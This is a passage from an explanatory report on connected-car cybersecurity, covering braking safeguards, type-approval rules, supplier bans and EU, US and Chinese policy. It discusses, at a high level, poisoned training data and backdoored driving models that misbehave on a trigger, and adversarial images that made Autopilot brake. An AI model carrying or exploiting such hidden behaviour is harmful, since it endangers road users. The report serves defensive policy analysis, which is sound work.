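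Requiring two sensors to agree before a car brakes at full force would weaken its braking in some emergencies, because the second sensor will sometimes miss a real obstacle. If each sensor independently missed 1% of obstacles, braking would be weaker in almost 2% of emergencies. Regulators and carmakers would have to weigh the resulting crashes against attacks that may never happen.

An attacker with valid credentials can send connected cars false radio warnings of hard braking ahead. MIRAGE, a Purdue University detector described in the VehicleSec programme, calculates the sender's speed from its reported positions to check whether it really slowed down. In simulation, it detected 88.3% of the false warnings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. It also limits the receiving car's response according to a standard model of how drivers follow one another, which reduced the average severity of braking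 by 75%. This limit may matter more than the detection rate, because it still helps when MIRAGE fails to recognise a false warning.

### Driver override

The last safeguard is the driver, who can usually cancel automatic braking with the accelerator and oppose unwanted acceleration with the brakes. This works against a forged request or a faulty driving model as long as the brake and motor controllers still respond to the pedals. In the Teslas that braked by mistake, drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator.

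They had time to do so because the braking was mostly moderate. If a car brakes at 9 m/s² and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car will have lost 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) by then. A driver who isn't watching the road will take longer, and may not realise that pressing the accelerator is the right response. In a car without pedals, the passengers can't override anything unless the manufacturer gives them another control.

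An insider who can install signed software in the brake or motor controller can also make that controller ignore the pedals. The 2010 experiments showed this is possible even with hydraulic brakes. To guard against it, designers would need a connection that software cannot interrupt, such as a hydraulic circuit that bypasses the brake unit's valves or a switch that physically disconnects the drive motor. The bypass would remove anti-lock braking from that circuit, and using the switch in fast traffic would be dangerous because the car would lose drive power.

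## Cybersecurity rules and restrictions on suppliers

Carmakers decide which of these safeguards to build in, but in the EU, Japan and many other countries they cannot sell a vehicle type until it is officially certified as meeting the rules. This certification, called type approval, has covered cybersecurity in the EU since 2022. The rules work best when the carmaker is trying to keep attackers out, and do much less to stop a carmaker or supplier from adding a harmful function itself, perhaps under pressure from its government. The United States has responded to this risk by banning most Chinese software from connected cars, while the EU is still debating how extensive its restrictions should be.

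### What an approval authority examines

UN Regulation 155, the cybersecurity rule, applies to both the carmaker and the car. The carmaker needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. This system consists of the procedures it uses to identify and reduce risks, test the results, and watch for attacks on cars it has already sold. The procedures must also cover risks from suppliers.

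For each vehicle type, the carmaker must work out which parts are critical, assess the risks to them and show what it has done about those risks. An annex lists threats the carmaker has to consider, including attacks through its own servers, abuse of access by its staff, and forged updates. The approval authority checks the documents. The authority or a testing organisation then tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks, to confirm that the car has the protections the carmaker described. The regulation doesn't require anyone to read the source code, and it sets no minimum for details such as the length of an authentication tag.

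In the EU, the rule has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The Jeep Cherokee, Tesla Model S and Nissan Leaf that researchers attacked were all built before the rule applied, so those attacks provide little evidence of how well it works.

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to manage software updates through a certified system, which an authority reassesses at least every three years. The carmaker must record which software its cars contain, protect updates against forgery and tell owners about them. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. A carmaker that wants to change something the authority has approved, such as how the brakes perform, must apply for an extension of the approval.

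However, carmakers themselves verify what their updates contain. Experts raised this problem during a joint EU study of the risks, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group, which brings together the member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concluded that the existing rules don't adequately cover malicious updates.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can cover devices that people add to a car later. It excludes cars themselves, because Regulation 155 covers them, but includes components sold separately that are not spare parts. The insurer's plug-in device that gave researchers control of a Corvette's brakes would probably count as such a component.

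#### How carmakers rate a risk

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, sets out how to assess and manage these risks. It is voluntary, but many carmakers use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. The assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. Identify what needs protection, such as the requests that reach the brake unit.
2. Describe how an attacker could interfere with it, for example by getting from the touchscreen through the gateway.
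3. Rate the possible harm to safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy.
4. Rate how feasible the attack is. A common method considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment it would take.
5. Combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard also requires a carmaker and its suppliers to agree on who does which part of this work. It doesn't prescribe particular protections.

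A forged request for full braking on a motorway would get the worst rating for safety, so its risk value depends mainly on how feasible the attack is. The feasibility rating can go out of date because AI has reduced the expertise needed, as the Elecbrakes case showed. A carmaker that dismissed an attack in 2022 because it required rare expertise should reassess it.

The method is awkward to apply to insiders. A supplier's own programmers already have the time, expertise, knowledge and access, so hiding a function in a brake unit would be highly feasible for them. They are unlikely to do it because they normally have no reason to, but the feasibility rating doesn't measure motive.

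#### Trained models and their data

Regulation 155 covers the whole vehicle, so a carmaker can't exclude the driving model on the grounds that it is a neural network. The regulation's list of threats explicitly includes manipulated sensor inputs, as the NIS Cooperation Group points out, and these include adversarial examples. But the list dates from 2020 and doesn't name poisoned training data. An approval authority could ask how a carmaker vets its labelling firms, but it has no prescribed test for hidden behaviour, and no published detection method is reliable enough to serve as one.

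The EU's AI Act deals with training data more directly. Its requirements for high-risk systems include data quality and cybersecurity, and Article 15 names both data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained models. These requirements apply to cars only indirectly, through type-approval rules, which must take them into account for AI systems that serve as safety components. When the group completed its assessment, full implementation was due on 2 August 2027.

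Cybersecurity rules could make carmakers keep records of where their training data came from and who labelled it, which would help catch a careless attacker. Separate EU rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to record data and report incidents, which could help investigators look for a backdoor's trigger.

### The EU's assessment of connected cars

The joint assessment is dated 30 January 2026. The European Commission published it two weeks later along with its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), a set of general recommendations on suppliers.

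National experts first listed risks from malicious acts, then rated each one for impact and likelihood. Delegates discussed the results in a workshop and drew up the conclusions. Of 107 risks, 14 received "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. The table groups these 14 and shows whether the group thought type approval addresses them if carmakers and authorities apply it properly.

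| Area | Top risks | Addressed by type approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | An attacker misleads it with adversarial techniques; an attacker reaches it from another system in the car | Yes |
| Driving software | A hostile country alters it during training | Not sufficiently |
| Vehicle control | An attacker disrupts a moving car through its radio interfaces; makes the battery overheat and burn; manipulates control units | Yes |
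| Communications | An attacker uses them to reach other systems | Yes |
| Sensors | An attacker gets from the sensors into other systems; gets from other systems into the sensors | Yes |
| Servers and shared software | An attacker puts a backdoor in a widely used open-source library; delivers malicious software through an over-the-air update | Yes |
| Charging | An attacker overcharges the battery, which could explode | Charging operators come under another law |
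| Suppliers | A hostile country forces a carmaker to add hidden functions; forces a parts supplier to do so | Not sufficiently |

In both supplier scenarios, a government physically sabotages many vehicles by ordering a company in its jurisdiction to add malicious hardware, software, updates or settings. The company already has access to the cars, so it can bypass many of the controls that type approval requires and hide the change in an ordinary update. In the training scenario, the driving system behaves normally until it encounters a particular situation abroad or receives a command, and then it misinterprets the road or is used as a weapon.

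The group explained that type approval exists mainly to ensure traffic safety, and that the organisations that carry it out lack the resources to deal with organised, possibly government-backed attacks. Osborne Clarke's *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026), a law firm's commentary, takes the same view of Regulations 155 and 156.

The group is right about the gap, but its ratings are a poor guide to how likely such sabotage is. It gives a "medium" likelihood both to the manipulation of control units, which researchers have done many times, and to a government turning a fleet of cars into weapons, which nobody has done. Elsewhere it calls abuse by a manufacturer "unlikely", and an attack through a supplier with military links a "black swan" that is "not highly likely".

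Some of the evidence also falls short of supporting the scenarios. In 2020, researchers made a car on Autopilot stop in the middle of a road by showing a road sign for a split second in a digital billboard advertisement. They also made the system brake for a projected image of a pedestrian. This is good evidence that outsiders can cause false braking, but the researchers did not tamper with the system's training. The group knew of no recorded attack on the AI in a car, and warned that one would be hard to prove or attribute.

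To show that manufacturers can control vehicles remotely, the group cites a tractor maker that disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine, and several carmakers' anti-theft services. These cases are solid, but Nissan's service, for example, prevents a car from starting and doesn't brake a moving one. The group also writes that a bus operator's researchers found an undisclosed function for stopping a bus. But the operator, Ruter, had inferred from the Yutong bus's connection that stopping it remotely was possible in theory.

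In non-binding recommendations, the group advises the Commission and member states to find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, which are those that authorities judge open to pressure from a foreign government to act against their customers. The priorities are communications, driving software and any vehicle controls that can receive remote updates. The group also advises countries to give themselves the power to restrict or exclude such suppliers, and to encourage the use of several suppliers instead of one.

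### The proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act

The Commission had already proposed making such restrictions binding. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act, proposed on 20 January 2026, would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including transport. Under the original proposal, the Commission or at least three member states could ask for an EU-wide risk assessment of a supply chain, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission could also designate a country as a source of cybersecurity risk, and the EU could then treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk.

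The 36-month deadline for removing equipment from high-risk suppliers, often mentioned in news reports, applies to mobile networks, not cars. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* describes a proposal by EU governments to make the deadline more flexible, while El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reports a move in the European Parliament to cut it to two years.

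In June, several ministers called the power to exclude suppliers the most sensitive and controversial point in the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Part of the dispute is about who should decide. National security is a matter for each member state, and Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) notes that an adviser to the EU's highest court had recently reaffirmed this in *Elisa Eesti*. But if each country decides alone, a carmaker could face 27 different lists of banned suppliers. The employers' federation BusinessEurope prefers a single EU approach for this reason, though its *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) also asks for stronger legal safeguards and more certainty for investors.

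*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that at the end of November the member states dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. The EU could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the decision and suggested it could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the decision.

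The member states and Parliament still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law. Judging companies one by one is fairer to those that present little risk, but it is slower, and a company can get around a listing by changing its name or selling through a subsidiary. To be of much use for cars, a list must also cover companies well down the supply chain, because a European carmaker may buy a telematics unit from a European supplier that bought the radio module in China.

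### The American ban on Chinese software and hardware

The United States has no type approval for cars, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has gone further than the EU in restricting suppliers. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Commerce Department adopted a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, and the Trump administration has kept it.

The rule covers software that handles a car's wireless communication with the outside world, such as the software in a telematics unit, and software for automated driving systems that can do all of the driving themselves, at least in some conditions. The software ban starts with model year 2027, whose cars can go on sale in 2026. From model year 2030, the rule also restricts communication hardware. Companies with significant Chinese ownership face restrictions on selling connected cars even if they make the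 cars outside China.

The rule leaves out much of the software closest to the brakes. It exempts firmware that directly controls a piece of hardware, and it doesn't cover driver assistance that needs constant supervision. A brake control unit with Chinese firmware can therefore remain legal if it has no wireless connection of its own. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to send a command to the car or replace its software remotely, but it does little about a hidden function already in the brake unit that is triggered by something other than a radio signal, such as a date.

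#### Ford, Volvo and Polestar

A company that can't comply with the rule can ask the Commerce Department for an authorisation. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters story from June, gives several examples.

Ford builds its Lincoln Nautilus in China and had already been selling it in the United States. The company said that American staff develop the car's software, but it needed government approval because workers install the software in China. Ford expected to begin importing the 2027 model in January, which gave it about six months to get an authorisation. The rule is broad enough to cover software that is only installed in China. Installers could alter the software, but that risk is much smaller than the risk from having it written there, and checking its signature and hash after the car arrives could reduce the risk further.

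Volvo Cars said in May that it had received an authorisation, which it needed because the Chinese company Geely controls it. Its cars must still meet the rule's technical requirements. Geely also owns most of Polestar, which declined to say whether it had applied but said it was working with the government to meet the rules.

The Commerce Department doesn't publish applications or decisions, so outsiders can't tell what the government demanded of Volvo or whether it would demand the same of Polestar. The department may have good reasons to keep technical details secret, but other carmakers can't learn from unpublished decisions.

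The hardware restrictions will probably be more disruptive than the software ban, since replacing a part can mean finding a new factory to make it. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. The suppliers' association MEMA asked in 2024 whether a single line of code written in China would trigger the restrictions. The tyre maker Pirelli warned that the rule might force it to stop selling one of its products in the United States because it has a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint.

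#### The Senate bill

A stricter bill in Congress, backed by members of both parties, would ban Chinese vehicles from the American market and prohibit connected-vehicle components and related technologies. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reported that the Senate's commerce committee was due to vote on the bill on 15 July. It had not become law later that month. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, wrote that the bill's ownership thresholds could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China.

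### China's requirement for remote management

China is requiring some new vehicles in its domestic market to have the kind of connections that worry American lawmakers. On 2 July 2026, its industry ministry released a national safety standard for new vehicles with intelligent driver assistance. According to Kong, these vehicles must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The requirement applies to newly approved models from January 2027.

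"Remote management" could range from checking a car's software version and sending it an update to stopping or immobilising the car. Between these, it could let the manufacturer switch off a faulty assistance function, as Tesla did with automatic emergency braking in 2021. Kong's report doesn't establish which of these the standard requires, or whether officials could use the connection themselves, so it isn't evidence that the Chinese government will be able to brake cars.

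Safety is a good argument for the milder forms, which let a manufacturer repair a faulty assistance system within days, but an attacker who took over the manufacturer's servers could use the same connection. The standard applies to models approved in China. A manufacturer could disable the connection in cars for export, but building all its cars alike may be cheaper.

### Should governments exclude suppliers by country?

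On 4 November 2026, 14 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to have ENISA assess the threat from BYD's cars, and possibly to put the company on a list of high-risk suppliers. They also asked whether it would exclude BYD from public contracts and keep Chinese vehicles away from sensitive sites. AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026) reports that François Kalfon, the French member who led the request, cited China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to cooperate with the state. The Commission normally has six weeks to answer, so its reply would be due by about 16 December.

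The request is mainly about spying. Cars have cameras, microphones and satellite positioning, and some park at military bases. BYD replied that nobody can access its European data from China and that it doesn't make such data available to anyone there. Even if this is true, it doesn't rule out sabotage, because a company can send a car a harmful update without receiving any data from it.

Anadolu Ajansı's *Avrupa Parlamentosu üyelerinden BYD marka otomobillere güvenlik gerekçesiyle kısıtlama çağrısı* reports Kalfon's argument that Europe shouldn't wait for proof of spying before acting. The argument is stronger for sabotage. Spying does its damage gradually, and a government can respond once it finds out. An order to stop or crash thousands of cars might come only once, at the start of a war, when the government giving it would no longer care much about the manufacturer's reputation.

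Opponents can point out that nobody has publicly shown a backdoor for controlling the driving of a Chinese car. Tests of the Yutong bus and the BYD Shark 6 found remote access and ordinary flaws. That offers limited reassurance, because tests can miss a well-hidden function, as emissions tests did with Volkswagen's defeat device. But the difficulty of testing can't by itself justify excluding Chinese companies, since it also applies to a German supplier's code. The case for treating countries differently has to rest on a political judgement about how likely a government is to force a company to cause harm.

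A more serious objection is that excluding Chinese suppliers wouldn't keep out hackers from China or other countries. Researchers have found dangerous flaws in American, Japanese and European cars. In 2023, for instance, researchers used Bluetooth to break into a Tesla Model 3's touchscreen system, then got past its gateway and onto its CAN buses. A government that wanted to stop cars in Europe could look for a similar flaw or break into a European carmaker's update server. This would be harder than giving orders to a company at home, and the carmaker would be trying to stop it, so a ban on suppliers would still remove an easier route.

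Restrictions also have drawbacks, and because they benefit domestic industry, people suspect the motives behind them. In Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026), China's trade promotion agency calls the EU's plans discriminatory and says they go beyond what security requires. The agency is defending China's exporters, but a ban on Chinese cars would also protect Western carmakers from cheaper competitors, whatever its purpose. One test of motive is whether a government accepts technical safeguards that a company offers. Volvo's authorisation suggests that the United States sometimes does, though the Senate bill would give it less freedom to do so.

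Excluding suppliers can also concentrate the risk. If ten suppliers each have a tenth of the market and a government excludes three, the other seven will average about 14% each. An attacker who breaks into one of them can then reach more cars. This is a reason to combine any exclusion with the EU group's advice to use several suppliers.

Governments could instead restrict what any manufacturer can do remotely, whatever its nationality. Ruter plans to hold back updates to its buses for inspection. Private owners can't do this, but an independent organisation could hold one of the keys needed to approve an update. It would sign only after checking the contents, so a manufacturer under pressure couldn't change a fleet alone. This would slow urgent repairs, and it wouldn't affect code already in the millions of cars bought before any of these rules applied.
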